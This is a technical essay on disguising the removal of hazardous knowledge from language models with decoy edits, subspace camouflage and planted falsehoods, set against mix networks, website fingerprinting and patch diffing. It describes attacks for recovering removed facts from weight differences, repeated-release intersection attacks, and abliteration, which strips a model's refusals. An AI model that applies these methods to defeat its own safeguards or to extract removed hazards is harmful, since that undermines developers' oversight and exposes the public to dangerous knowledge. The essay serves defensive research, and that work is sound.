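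p = r / (r + k − 1).

| How many times as plausible the target is (r) | Target's probability among 20 changes | Changes needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 11 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 | 21% | 96 |
| 10 | 34% | 191 |
| 50 | 72% | 951 |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of decoys needed for a chosen probability p: k − 1 = r(1 − p)/p. A probability of 5% requires 19 decoys for every unit of r. If r is 50, the developer needs 950 decoys, and could make that many edits to film facts fairly easily with MEMIT. But if the observer finds a pathogen method 1,000 times as plausible as a film fact, the developer needs 19,000.

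Improving a few decoys does more than adding many weak ones. With r at 50 and 20 total changes, replacing four of the 19 decoys with ones as plausible as the target lowers the target's probability from 72% to 19%. Decoys that look more worrying than the target work even better, as the first row of the table shows. A developer worried about an obscure method could therefore hide it behind subjects that outsiders already suspect.

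The developer has to guess r because it depends on the observer's beliefs. Decoy passwords have the same problem. A system can store 19 of them beside each real one, but programs trained on leaked passwords sometimes pick out the real one much more often than chance, because people choose passwords in recognisable ways. A developer's decoys may also follow a pattern. If they always come from a public list of hazards and the target isn't on that list, the target will stand out however dangerous the decoys sound.

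#### What a convincing decoy gives away

A decoy that looks dangerous is usually closely related to useful knowledge, like the introductory virology that Li and colleagues' model lost. Removing nineteen decoys in similar subjects would risk the same kind of damage each time, with no safety benefit to the people who lost the knowledge.

Decoy removals that target real hazards avoid that objection, because the model is safer without them. But like a batch of real removals, they give anyone who kept the old weights a list of hazards to extract.

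The best decoys would sound dangerous but be useless to an attacker, such as a method that every textbook describes or one that has never worked. The old version must contain knowledge of a decoy's subject, so an invented pathogen wouldn't work. An observer who questioned the old version would find that there was nothing to remove. Experts may also recognise a harmless decoy. If an observer can dismiss 15 of the 19 decoys and finds the rest as plausible as the target, the target's probability rises from 5% to 20%.

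Even so, such decoys can waste an attacker's time. Someone who has to test 20 equally plausible methods in a laboratory, one at a time, will need 10.5 tests on average to find the target. The delay matters less to someone who can recognise the right method by reading the old model's answers.

### Imitating a trace in the weights

Sun and colleagues designed *subspace camouflage* to defeat their own KSTER attack, which relies on the rows of ΔWC being weighted sums of the edited names' keys. The defence mixes the keys of other names into those rows without weakening the real edits. For MEMIT, it works as follows:

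1. The developer computes the ordinary weight change ΔW for its N edits, whose keys form the matrix K.
2. It picks N unrelated names as decoys, puts them into a stock sentence such as "The mother tongue of [name] is", and runs the sentences through the old model to get the decoys' keys, D.
3. It forms the mixed keys M = K + α(‖K‖/‖D‖)D. The fraction puts the two sets of keys on the same scale, and α is the strength of the camouflage.
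4. It looks for a new weight change ΔW′ that meets two conditions. The rows of ΔW′C must be weighted sums of the mixed keys, which misleads the attack, and ΔW′K must equal ΔWK, which keeps the edits working.

Only one weight change meets both conditions:

ΔW′ = ΔWK (MᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ MᵀC⁻¹.

Multiplying it by K cancels the inverse and leaves ΔWK. In practice the developer adds a tiny constant before taking the inverse, to keep the calculation stable.

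In the earlier three-number example, Alice's key is (1, 0, 1), Bob's is (0, 1, 1), Carol's is (1, 1, 0), and C has 1, 1 and ½ on its diagonal. This time the developer edits only Alice and uses Bob as the decoy. Their keys have the same length, so the mixed key is Alice's plus α times Bob's. The last column shows how far the update moves Bob's value compared with Alice's.

| Strength α | Mixed key | Alice's score | Bob's score | Carol's score | Change to Bob relative to Alice |
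|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 5 | (1, 5, 6) | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.31 |

At a strength of 5, the attack would pick Bob, and Alice would look only slightly more suspicious than Carol, whom the developer did not target. But the update would also change Bob more than it changes Alice. The effect on a decoy would usually be larger than in this example, where the two keys overlap a lot. If the keys did not overlap, Bob's value would move about α times as far as Alice's.

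#### How well the camouflage worked

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on Llama 3 with 100 edits, 100 decoys and a list of 2,000 names. The table gives their results for MEMIT on CounterFact. A higher average rank means the edited names were better hidden.

| Strength | Average rank, weight access | Average rank, output access | Recall, output access | Edits that worked | Accuracy on facts about decoys |
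|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 61 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 149 | 86 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 206 | 153 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 394 | 324 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 634 | 934 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

Without camouflage, the average rank of 51 means nearly perfect recovery. At a camouflage strength of 1, the average rank was 149, probably because the decoys took roughly the first 100 places and the edited names took the next 100, which would give an average of 150.5. In that case, an observer who kept 200 names instead of 100 would still have found nearly all the edits.

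At a strength of 5, the edited names were much better hidden and the edits still worked 96% of the time. But names in random order would have an average rank of about 1,000, so the edited ones still looked more suspicious than most. Raising the strength further can ruin the edits. With AlphaEdit, the success rate fell from 100% at a strength of 5 to 46% at 7.

The defence did worse on the question-and-answer facts in zsRE. With MEMIT, the edited names' average rank reached only 162 at a strength of 3 and 176 at a strength of 4, by which point the success rate had dropped to 0.59. These names may have stayed close behind the decoys. With ROME, an older method that changes one fact at a time, a strength of 3 did almost nothing on CounterFact, and even at 9 the edited name averaged 17th place.

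With output access, recall fell because the model's answers about the decoys changed more than its answers about the real names. The defence deliberately preserves the effect on the real names, so the answers about them should change as much as before. At a strength of 5, the observer's 100 picks included about three edited names, when random picks would find five, presumably because decoys filled most of the places. But the edited names averaged 324th out of 2,000, so an observer who expected decoys and looked further down the list would do better than chance. Someone who already suspected Alice could also ask both versions about her and see the answer change.

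This protection reduced the model's accuracy on facts about the decoys. At a strength of 5, accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.36 with MEMIT and from 0.52 to 0.22 with AlphaEdit. Subspace camouflage starts by imitating a trace, but it hides the edits from an observer with output access by damaging what the model knows about 100 unrelated subjects. The developer has little control over which facts about those subjects go wrong, unlike in a planned removal.

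#### What the security proof covers

Sun and colleagues prove that an observer who sees the weight change but doesn't know R, the matrix of residuals, can't tell whether the developer used camouflage, because an ordinary edit with the mixed keys and some other residuals would produce exactly the same change. They also prove that the observer can learn nothing about the true keys from the change beyond what the mixed keys reveal, because almost any other set of true keys could have produced it, given suitable residuals. The proofs require C and MᵀC⁻¹K to be invertible. The team argues that it is fair to assume the observer doesn't know R, because working it out would require the facts the observer is looking for.

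An observer who has a list of names and the old model may still learn a lot from the mixed keys, though. The proofs allow any matrix to serve as a set of keys, but each name produces a particular key that the observer can look up. In the example with a strength of 1, no name fits the weight change perfectly. After an ordinary edit, one would, so the observer would have a reason to suspect camouflage.

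The observer might even be able to match each decoy with the name it hides. At a strength of 5, the mixed key is (1, 5, 6). Removing the part of Bob's key that lies along the mixed key leaves about (−0.18, 0.11, −0.06). Doing the same to Alice's key leaves about (0.89, −0.56, 0.32), which is five times as long and points the opposite way. This happens because the mixed key is exactly Alice's key plus five times Bob's, so Alice's leftover part must cancel five times Bob's. Carol's leftover part doesn't cancel Bob's in this way. A computer could check all of the roughly two million pairs in a list of 2,000 names for this pattern, and the longer leftover part in a matching pair would belong to the edited name. Real keys would match less neatly, because the observer doesn't know the sentences the developer used. Sun and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind.

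Attackers can partly overcome a decoy defence by adapting to it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes another such defence, which uses a false signal to make it harder for attackers to edit a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The signal reduced the standard attack's success rate from more than 85% to less than 10%, but attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded up to 65% of the time.

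### Planting false content

A model that writes gibberish about one subject, or says it knows nothing about it, reveals the gap in its knowledge. A plausible false answer hides the gap better, as text generated by FUMA's unlearned models showed.

The true answer may still be in the model, however. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that generates passages about other people, replaces their names with the target's, and trains the model on the result. Afterwards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave New York City as the birthplace of the sixteenth-century writer Benedetto Varchi. This training adds false associations without removing the true one. The paper reports that yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions can often recover the original answer, because the model still favors the true option when the question includes it.

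False content can also spread to related facts. The experiments included the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in the German village of Rantzau. After the training, the model said that Rantzau was in the state of New York. Such errors mislead users who aren't interested in the target, and an observer could trace them back to the target.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues propose training the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The trained model refused more than 90% of open questions about the targets, usually saying it could find no information about the person. Refusing is more honest than giving a false answer and harder to reverse with a cleverly worded question. But it hides the removal less well, because anyone who asks about Wattenbach learns that the model has a gap there.

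#### Fool's Gold

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich tested planting falsehoods about dangerous subjects, though not to hide a removal. The models keep their hazardous knowledge and refuse to share it. Attackers often remove such refusals by *abliteration*, in which they find the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights so the model can no longer produce activations in that direction. *Fool's Gold* assumes this attack will succeed and trains the model to give false instructions once its refusals are gone.

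The developer first attacks its own model and collects its answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests. The attacked model then rewrites each answer to make one critical detail wrong, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps, changing as little else as possible. Next, the developer trains the model on these false answers while simulating the attack, so that the model learns to give them only in its attacked state. Two penalties keep the normal model refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones as before. Finally, the developer attacks the new model, samples 16 answers to each request, and trains it to prefer answers with a fatal flaw to usable ones.

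Simulating the attack during training made a large difference in a test with a harmless marker word. A model trained this way had a 0.5% probability of beginning its answers with the marker normally, and a probability of more than 99.9% after a real attack. With ordinary training and the same penalties, the probability was 78% normally and 0.1% after an attack.

Seven of the eight models tested met the study's targets. On requests outside the training data, between 51% and 90% of their answers after an attack had a fatal flaw, according to GPT-4.1. This was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for attacked models without the defence. A human expert who checked a sample was stricter about answers that GPT-4.1 had passed, and adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit.

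The table shows results for three of the models. The last column shows results when the attacker asked each question 64 times, took the most common value for each critical detail, and combined these values into one procedure.

| Model | Flawed answers without the defence | Flawed answers with it | Questions with a fully correct combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
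| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

A high rate of flawed answers does not hide the true value if the false values vary while the true one recurs, because a vote over repeated answers will still select it. Qwen3-14B often repeated the same false value, which could win the vote.

Outside information helps attackers too. With Qwen3-14B, an attacker able to check every value but not supply new ones could recover a correct procedure for 42% of the questions. Russinovich also fine-tuned the attacked model on 100 unchecked hazardous answers from another model. This cut the attacked model's rate of flawed answers from 83% to about 30%.

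The false answers were also partly distinguishable from true ones. Given labelled examples, a simple classifier using the model's activations ranked a flawed answer above a sound one 97% of the time. An attacker could use this to discard bad answers, but it would not supply the correct values. The weakness would be more serious for a developer that used planted falsehoods to hide a removal, because an observer might use a similar classifier to locate them.

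A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than a right one. Of the 1,408 false answers written for training, 8.8% might have increased the hazard. The same was true of 6.9% of the defended models' answers after an attack, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and considers making decoys that reliably fail safely an unsolved problem. People who innocently download an altered copy of such a model could receive confident falsehoods.

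The defence also works only if the developer has never published a version without the false content, which rules it out for most of the removals that need hiding. Anyone who has an earlier open-weight version can attack that one instead, or compare the two. Planted falsehoods might still protect a model on its first release.

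## Repeated releases and the lessons of mix networks

Decoys that hide a target in one release can expose it in the next. A developer may have to remove the same knowledge many times, because later training can bring it back and each new model trained on similar data learns it again. If the decoys change every time, an observer can look for the subject that recurs. Designers of anonymous email faced a similar problem decades ago. Their work suggests that a developer should keep the same decoys permanently, although this makes them more burdensome.

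### How a mix hides who writes to whom

Encryption hides what an email says but not who sent it to whom. Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, introduced mix servers to hide this as well:

1. Alice encrypts her message so that only Bob can read it, and adds Bob's address. She then adds a random string and encrypts everything again so that only the mix can open it.
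2. The mix collects messages of equal size from many senders.
3. It removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the random strings and sends out the whole batch in alphabetical order, so the order of arrival reveals nothing.

An observer can see one message leave Alice and another reach Bob, but can't match them, because a message looks completely different without its outer layer. The random string stops the observer from checking guesses. Without it, anyone could encrypt an outgoing message with the mix's public key and see which incoming message it matched.

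Chaum also used dummy messages. If Alice puts the same number of messages into every batch, adding dummies sent to random addresses when she has too few real ones, an observer can't tell when she is really writing to someone. Sending a random number of dummies takes fewer messages, but he warned that it might allow statistical attacks.

Later designs differ mainly in when the mix sends messages on. Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson compared several in *From a Trickle to a Flood*. The table shows three, each with its nearest equivalent for model updates.

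| Mix | When it sends messages | Equivalent for model updates | Drawback for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | When it has collected n | Wait until n changes are ready | An urgent removal may wait a long time |
| Timed | At fixed intervals | Release on a fixed schedule | A release may contain only one removal |
| Pool | As above, but it keeps back some messages chosen at random | Hold some finished removals for a later release | Some hazards stay in the public model longer |

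A pool makes it harder to link a message to the time it was sent. A developer could use one to hide what prompted a removal. If a journal describes a hazardous method in March and the next update comes out in April, an observer will suspect that method first. The suspicion would be weaker if the developer often delayed removals by one or two releases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A mix hides which sender wrote to which recipient, and it still does this when an observer can see the full list of recipients. But with a model update, the list of changes is itself sensitive.

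Encryption also makes all the messages in a mix look alike, but a developer can't encrypt a removal. The new model has to work without the removed knowledge, so anyone who suspects that a particular pathogen method was removed can ask both versions about it and ignore the other 19 changes. Chaum's random string prevents this kind of guess-checking, but model updates have no equivalent. Shuffling doesn't help either, since all the changes in an update arrive at once.

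Batching and decoys provide only part of a mix's protection. A mix also automatically makes messages look alike, while a developer has to make every other change match the hidden removal in strength, form and plausibility.

### Filling a batch with known changes

An attacker can defeat a threshold mix by supplying all but one of the messages in a batch. In this *n − 1 attack*, the attacker delays Alice's message until the mix is empty, then lets it in along with n − 1 messages of their own. They recognise their own messages when these come out, so the remaining one must be Alice's. Against a timed mix, the attacker can instead block everyone else's messages for one period. Serjantov and colleagues point out that Alice's message can also be alone in a timed mix without an attack, when few people are sending mail.

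A pool forces the attacker to send more messages. If a mix sends 100 messages at a time and keeps 60, the attacker must send about 500 before the expected number of other people's messages still inside falls below one, and about 900 to be 99% sure that none are left. The attacker must then send more to push Alice's message out.

Outsiders can sometimes add changes to a model update too, for example by reporting harmful answers or asking the developer to delete personal data. If an observer requested 15 of the 20 changes in an update, only five candidates remain, and a random guess is right 20% of the time instead of 5%. An observer can also rule out changes without an attack if the developer announces them or users know why it made them. When developers count how many changes hide a target, they should leave out any that outsiders can explain.

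An observer can't easily stop a developer from making other changes, but an urgent fix released on its own has the same effect as a blocked mix. The developer has the advantage of controlling what goes into the update, so it can add decoys to a batch that is too small.

However, dummies do not fully protect a mix. If the mix adds one dummy each time it sends messages, an attacker who has removed everyone else's messages is left with two and can follow both through the network. In the scheme that Serjantov and colleagues examined, every dummy ended at a mix, so the message that reached a person was the real one. Similarly, an observer who has narrowed an update down to two candidates can wait to see how the developer treats each in later releases.

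### The same target in two releases

Chaum's mix must not process the same message twice, because an observer can trace a message that appears in two incoming batches and two outgoing ones. The mix can prevent this by discarding the second copy. If hazardous knowledge returns to a model, however, the developer has to remove it again, even though repeating the removal can help an observer identify it.

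Suppose there are 1,000 subjects that a developer might plausibly remove, and each release removes 20 of them: the target and 19 decoys. The observer can find all 20 but can't tell which is the target. The developer then removes the target again in the next release, with 19 new decoys chosen at random from the other 999 subjects. Each earlier decoy has a 19/999 chance of being chosen again, so the expected number that reappear is

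19 × 19/999 ≈ 0.36.

The observer compares the two lists and keeps only the subjects on both. The table shows what happens if the developer continues this way.

| Releases compared | Earlier decoys expected to remain | Chance that only the target remains | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.007 | 99% | More than 99% |

Researchers call this an *intersection attack*. It works even though each release on its own hides the target among 20 equally likely candidates.

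The example assumes that the observer knows the developer removed the target again. If the observer thinks there is only a 50% chance of this and finds exactly one subject on both lists, that subject is the target with a probability of about 72%. The observer may also miss some changes. With a success rate of 68%, like that of Sun and colleagues' observer with output access, and independent misses in the two releases, the target would appear on both lists only 46% of the time.

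Drawing decoys from a smaller group slows the attack. If only 40 subjects look dangerous enough to serve as convincing decoys, and the developer uses only those, about nine of the earlier decoys will reappear in the second release. The observer then has about ten candidates instead of one or two. But after five releases, only about one decoy will remain alongside the target.

### Keeping the same decoys

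The intersection attack fails if the developer removes the same 20 subjects in every release. The observer gets the same list each time, so the probability they assign to the real target stays at 5% if the decoys are equally plausible. This resembles Chaum's rule that everyone should send the same number of messages in every batch, whether or not they have something to say.

Making decoys permanent also means users never get those subjects back. If the developer finds one new target per release and gives each its own 19 decoys, it will have removed 200 of the 1,000 subjects after ten releases. Sharing decoys between targets would remove fewer subjects, but a random guess would be more likely to hit a target. One small advantage for the developer is that if a decoy subject later proves dangerous, the model has already lost that knowledge and the next update needn't show any new change.

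Restoring a decoy reveals that it was a decoy, because a developer wouldn't knowingly restore a capability it considered dangerous. If ten of the 19 decoys return, the observer can rule them out, and the chance that any given remaining capability is the target doubles to 10%. If all 19 return, only the target is left. An observer might be less sure that a restored capability was a decoy if the developer sometimes restored real targets too, for instance because the knowledge had become widely available.

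Knowledge removed as a decoy can also return by accident, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning. A developer that tests and repairs only the target removal will reveal which removals were decoys. Each decoy needs the same tests and repairs as the target. The developer must also refuse to restore the harmless knowledge when users complain.

### When several organisations release separately

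Two organisations can together expose a secret even if each protects it well on its own. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish k-anonymous patient records. Alice's employer knows her age and ZIP code and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first table and six in the second match her, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has it.

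The researchers tested this *composition attack* on two sets of census records, treating each person's occupation as the secret. They took two overlapping samples from each set, made each sample k-anonymous separately and tried to identify the occupations of the 5,000 people who appeared in both. With k = 5, they could identify the exact occupation of about 12% of these people in one set and 60% in the other. The attack worked in the second set even though its groups averaged nearly 40 people, much larger than the minimum of 5.

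Larger values of k reduced the damage. With small groups, access to three or four releases exposed more people than access to two, but with large groups the extra releases made little difference. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness helped somewhat but did not solve the problem, because two groups can each contain a wide variety of occupations and still have only one in common.

AI developers could face the same attack if two of them removed the same hazardous method from their models. If each chose 19 decoys independently from the same 1,000 subjects, an observer could learn as much by comparing the two updates as by comparing two releases from one developer. Neither developer could prevent this alone. They could agree on a shared list of decoys, but they would have to tell each other at least the 20 subjects involved.

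Ganta and colleagues show that differential privacy does withstand composition attacks, whatever else the attacker knows. Developers can't simply apply it to removals, though. It would require

Pr[result if the subject is a target] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result if it is not],

and the same with the two cases swapped, where ε is a small number. But a developer always removes a target, so the result "the model still has this knowledge" has a probability of zero when the subject is a target. The rule would force that probability to be zero for every other subject too, and the developer would have to remove everything.

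### Targets that return only occasionally

A developer may repair only the removals that have worn off, so the same target might not appear in every release. An observer can then count how often each subject appears across releases. Danezis worked out when this kind of counting succeeds against a mix in *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2003).

In his model, each batch contains b messages, one of them from Alice. She has m correspondents and writes to one of them at random each time. The other senders each choose at random from all N possible recipients. Over many batches, the average share of messages that each person receives approaches

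Ō = (v + (b − 1)u) / b,

where v is the share of Alice's messages that go to that person and u is the share of everyone else's messages. The attacker can observe Ō and knows b and u, so they can solve for v:

v = bŌ − (b − 1)u.

The attack takes only averaging and subtraction, whereas an earlier version needed a search that could take impractically long. Once the attacker knows whom Alice usually writes to, they can go back to a single batch and identify the most likely recipient of her message.

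For model updates, let each release repair one of m real targets, chosen at random, and include 19 random decoys from the 1,000 subjects. Danezis's condition for the attack is m < N/(b − 1), which here means fewer than 53 targets. Below that number, a target comes up more often on purpose than it would by chance. His formula for the number of releases needed for 95% confidence about each subject can be written as

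t > [2(√(m − 1) + m√((N − 1)(b − 1))/N)]².

| Number of real targets | Releases needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 10 | 77 |
| 20 | 203 |

With five targets, each would have come up about six times after 29 releases, while most other subjects would have come up once or not at all. Publishing that many releases would take a developer nearly two and a half years with monthly updates, but under seven months with weekly ones. The attack is therefore a bigger threat to a frequently updated service than to an open-weight model with one or two releases a year.

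The observer also needs to know how often the developer uses each subject as a decoy. Keeping that secret might delay the attack, but a subject that keeps returning would still attract attention. A better defence is to repair decoys as often as targets. If every subject on a permanent list has the same chance of appearing in each release, the observer can't learn which are real by counting how often each appears.

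### Choosing between delay, decoys and secrecy

A mix can hide messages better by waiting for more of them to arrive or by sending more dummies. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das and colleagues, 2018) proved that a system can't combine strong anonymity with both low delay and little extra traffic against an attacker who can watch the whole network. Strong anonymity here means that the attacker's chance of success is negligible. A follow-up, *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020), showed that users who coordinate can do better than the original result allowed, though its subtitle says that coordination "is not enough".

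The proof is about communication networks and doesn't apply directly to model updates, but developers face a similar choice. Suppose a developer finds one new target a month and wants 20 changes in each batch. Serjantov and colleagues give the average delay in a threshold mix as (n − 1)/2r, where n is the number of real targets the developer waits for and r is the rate at which they arrive. If the developer waits for 20 real targets, removals are delayed by 9.5 months on average. With 15 decoys, it needs only five targets and the average delay drops to two months. With 19, it can release each removal at once.

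Delay is worse for a developer than for someone sending an email, because the hazardous capability remains available in the meantime. A batch containing only real targets still gives observers a list of hazards.

### What padding web traffic costs

Website fingerprinting provides the best evidence on how well decoy traffic works as attacks improve. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, encrypts traffic, divides it into cells of equal size and passes it through three relays. But someone watching the user's connection can see when cells travel and in which direction, and each website produces a recognisable pattern. Attackers train classifiers on these patterns to work out which site a person is visiting. The traffic keeps a trace of its content, as a change in a model's weights does.

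Defenders add dummy packets, delay real ones, or do both. The table describes four defences and gives the highest published attack accuracy against each, according to *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025). Such tests often use about 100 websites, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

| Defence | How it changes the traffic | Delays real packets | Highest attack accuracy |
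|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD (adaptive padding) | Adds dummies during gaps | No | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Adds random dummies, mostly early in a page load | No | 95.9% |
| RegulaTor | Smooths out surges | Yes | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | Sends packets at fixed rates and rounds up the length | Yes | 25.3% |

Tamaraw is a more efficient version of an earlier defence called BuFLO, which sends packets of fixed size at fixed intervals. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* that BuFLO weakened several attacks but used too much bandwidth and time to be practical.

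Tamaraw still adds a lot of overhead. In one common setting, Khajavi and Wang measured 106% more data and 53% more loading time. When they rounded traffic lengths up more coarsely, so that more websites looked the same, the average overhead on one dataset reached 258% for data and 199% for loading time. FRONT adds much less. *WFDefProxy* (2021) reports that it added 68% more data and almost no delay in tests on the live Tor network.

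Tamaraw's extra overhead provides a mathematical guarantee. Page loads padded to the same length look identical, so even a perfect attacker can only guess the most common website in each group. The lower-overhead defences in the table have no such guarantee, and better classifiers have steadily weakened them. In *RegulaTor* (2020), the two strongest attacks identified 66% and 70% of page loads protected by a heavy version of FRONT, and 35% and 23% of those protected by a light version of RegulaTor. Five years later, the highest published figures were 95.9% for FRONT and 67.4% for RegulaTor.

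Attacks also now need less computing power. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Order Matters*, trained a small neural network without a graphics processor. It identified 54% of page loads protected by FRONT and 94% of unprotected ones. The best of their simpler classifiers, which relied partly on packet counts, identified 38.5% of the protected loads. Shuffling the packets within each page load reduced the neural network's accuracy to 7.6%, which suggests that FRONT disguises the amount of traffic better than its order. Decoys that imitate only one trace of a removal have a similar weakness, because other traces can still expose the real removal.

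It was long unclear whether these attacks work outside the laboratory. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tested them on real Tor traffic recorded at the first relay. When 9% of page loads were to websites the attacker was looking for, the best attack found 92% of these visits, and about 96% of its identifications were correct. Tor can now split a user's traffic between two routes, which hides part of it from each relay. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, this reduced the share of visits found to 52%, but the share was 88% when the attacker's relay had a faster connection and so attracted more of the traffic. Splitting a removal across several model releases would probably help even less, because an observer can download all of them.

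Researchers are trying to reduce the extra data and time that guaranteed protection requires. Khajavi and Wang's defence starts each page load with Tamaraw's general settings, then switches to lighter ones once it identifies which group of similar traffic patterns the load belongs to. In the common setting, this reduced the extra data from 106% to 95% and the extra time from 53% to 47%. Smaller groups allow larger reductions, but attackers can then succeed more often. The reductions are also smaller on websites that the system has not seen before.

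Cui and colleagues describe a field in which defenders mostly react to new attacks and often test against classifiers that have not been retrained on defended traffic. Developers of open-weight models would be in a worse position because they can't withdraw the two versions an observer has downloaded, so a decoy has to withstand tools invented years later.

The nearest equivalent of Tamaraw would be to release updates on a fixed schedule and treat the same number of subjects with the same strength each time, even when there is no new target. If the list of subjects never changed, this would also prevent the intersection attack. A developer can't estimate the overhead from the percentages for web traffic, because a dummy packet wastes only bandwidth, while a decoy removal takes knowledge away from users.

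Even a guaranteed limit on an attacker's average success leaves some risk. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) found that attackers could be right much more often against Tamaraw if they named a website only when they were confident. A developer that tests its decoys should therefore measure observers' accuracy on the releases they are most confident about, as well as their overall accuracy.

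## What software patches show about bundling and decoys

Attackers can use a security patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the program before and after the patch, then attack computers that still run the old version. Removing a capability from a model creates the same problem, which software companies have dealt with for decades: the update can reveal the danger while old copies stay in use. Mixing fixes with ordinary changes has slowed attackers but not stopped them, and AI now makes the search much easier. Fake fixes can also waste attackers' time, but attackers can often expose them by testing each suspected flaw on the old program.

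### Turning a patch into an attack

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Many flaws arise because a program accepts input it should reject, and programmers usually fix them by adding a check. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it.

In the paper's example, a program takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a total of 2³² or more wraps around to almost zero, and far too little memory is set aside. The patched version continues only if the total is larger than the original number. Of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, only 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1 fail this check, and the same three inputs break the old version.

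The method finds such inputs in four steps:

1. A standard tool compares the two compiled programs and lists the new checks.
2. For each new check, the system builds a formula that describes the inputs that would reach the check and fail it.
3. A solver looks for an input that satisfies the formula.
4. The system runs this input on the old program to see whether it does any harm.

The team tried the method on five Microsoft programs and produced an exploit (an input that takes advantage of the flaw) for each, usually within a few minutes. The fastest took under 30 seconds, including the comparison. For three of the flaws, the team knew of no public exploit. The security firm Errata Security, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), called the paper's title overstated, because a finished attack takes many steps and the method automates only one. Several of the exploits did only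 crash the program at first, and the team had to launch them repeatedly to take control.

Other changes in the same update gave little protection. One update changed 21 functions and added five, but an attacker who started with the least-changed code would have reached the right check on the third try. For the other four programs, the first try would have been enough. If an update fixes several flaws, the attacker can repeat the steps for every new check.

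Brumley and colleagues considered whether companies could hide a fix by rewriting much of the program. So many changes would have overwhelmed their comparison tool, but a tool that compares what the code does could still find the fix if the rewrites were simple. When a model is retrained, an observer must similarly compare the two versions' behaviour instead of their weights.

### Finding security fixes among ordinary changes

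Firefox's developers used to add security fixes to a public code repository well before users received them. Many people assumed this was safe because attackers would have to find the fixes among many other changes. During the life of Firefox 3, the developers made 14,416 ordinary changes and 125 security fixes. In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) tested how well the ordinary changes hid the fixes.

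The easiest attack required no programming knowledge. Descriptions of changes often included a bug report number, and the public could not open reports about security flaws. An attacker could look up each number and see which reports were blocked. On 260 of 300 days, this would have revealed at least one security fix that users did not yet have.

After attackers noticed the leak, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, began to disguise the descriptions. Barth and colleagues therefore trained a classifier without them, using only:

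- the author of the change
- the main folder and type of file it affected
- its size and the size of the files
- the time of day and day of the week.

Each of these revealed very little on its own. The patch's author was the most useful, because only 38 of 516 contributors had written any security fixes. The four contributors with the highest share of such fixes all belonged to Mozilla's security group. Security fixes also tended to be shorter than other changes.

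For each day of the study, the researchers trained the classifier on fixes that Mozilla had already announced and used it to rank the changes made since the last security update. The classifier could not reliably separate fixes from other changes, and it gave many of both a score of about 0.01. But an attacker needs only one fix near the top of the list. Over eight months, the top-ranked change was a security fix 34% of the time.

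Barth and colleagues measured the harm in days of added exposure. If an attacker finds a flaw ten days before the update that fixes it, users face ten extra days of risk. The table assumes that the attacker recognises a security fix on reading it.

| Version and period | Changes read per day | Added exposure, using the classifier | Added exposure, reading at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 3, 229 days | 1 | 89 days | 47 days |
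| Firefox 3, 229 days | 2 | 148 days | 82 days |
| Firefox 3.5, about 5.5 months | 1 | 97 days | 25 days |
| Firefox 3.5, about 5.5 months | 2 | 113 days | 44 days |

For comparison, the 80% of users who updated fastest took an average of 3.4 days to install an update.

The last column matters more for batching because it covers the case where nothing distinguishes the fixes from the other changes. In Firefox 3, only one change in 116 was a security fix, but reading two random changes a day still added almost three months of exposure, because the attacker could keep reading and needed to find only one fix.

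The paper's formula for random searching simplifies to

average number of checks = (n + 1) / (s + 1),

where n is the number of changes and s is the number that matter. An observer who checks 100 changes will find a single target after 50.5 checks on average. If four of the 100 are real targets, the observer will find one of them after about 20. Replacing decoys with real targets therefore does nothing to slow the search for a particular target, and it helps an observer who would be happy with any of them.

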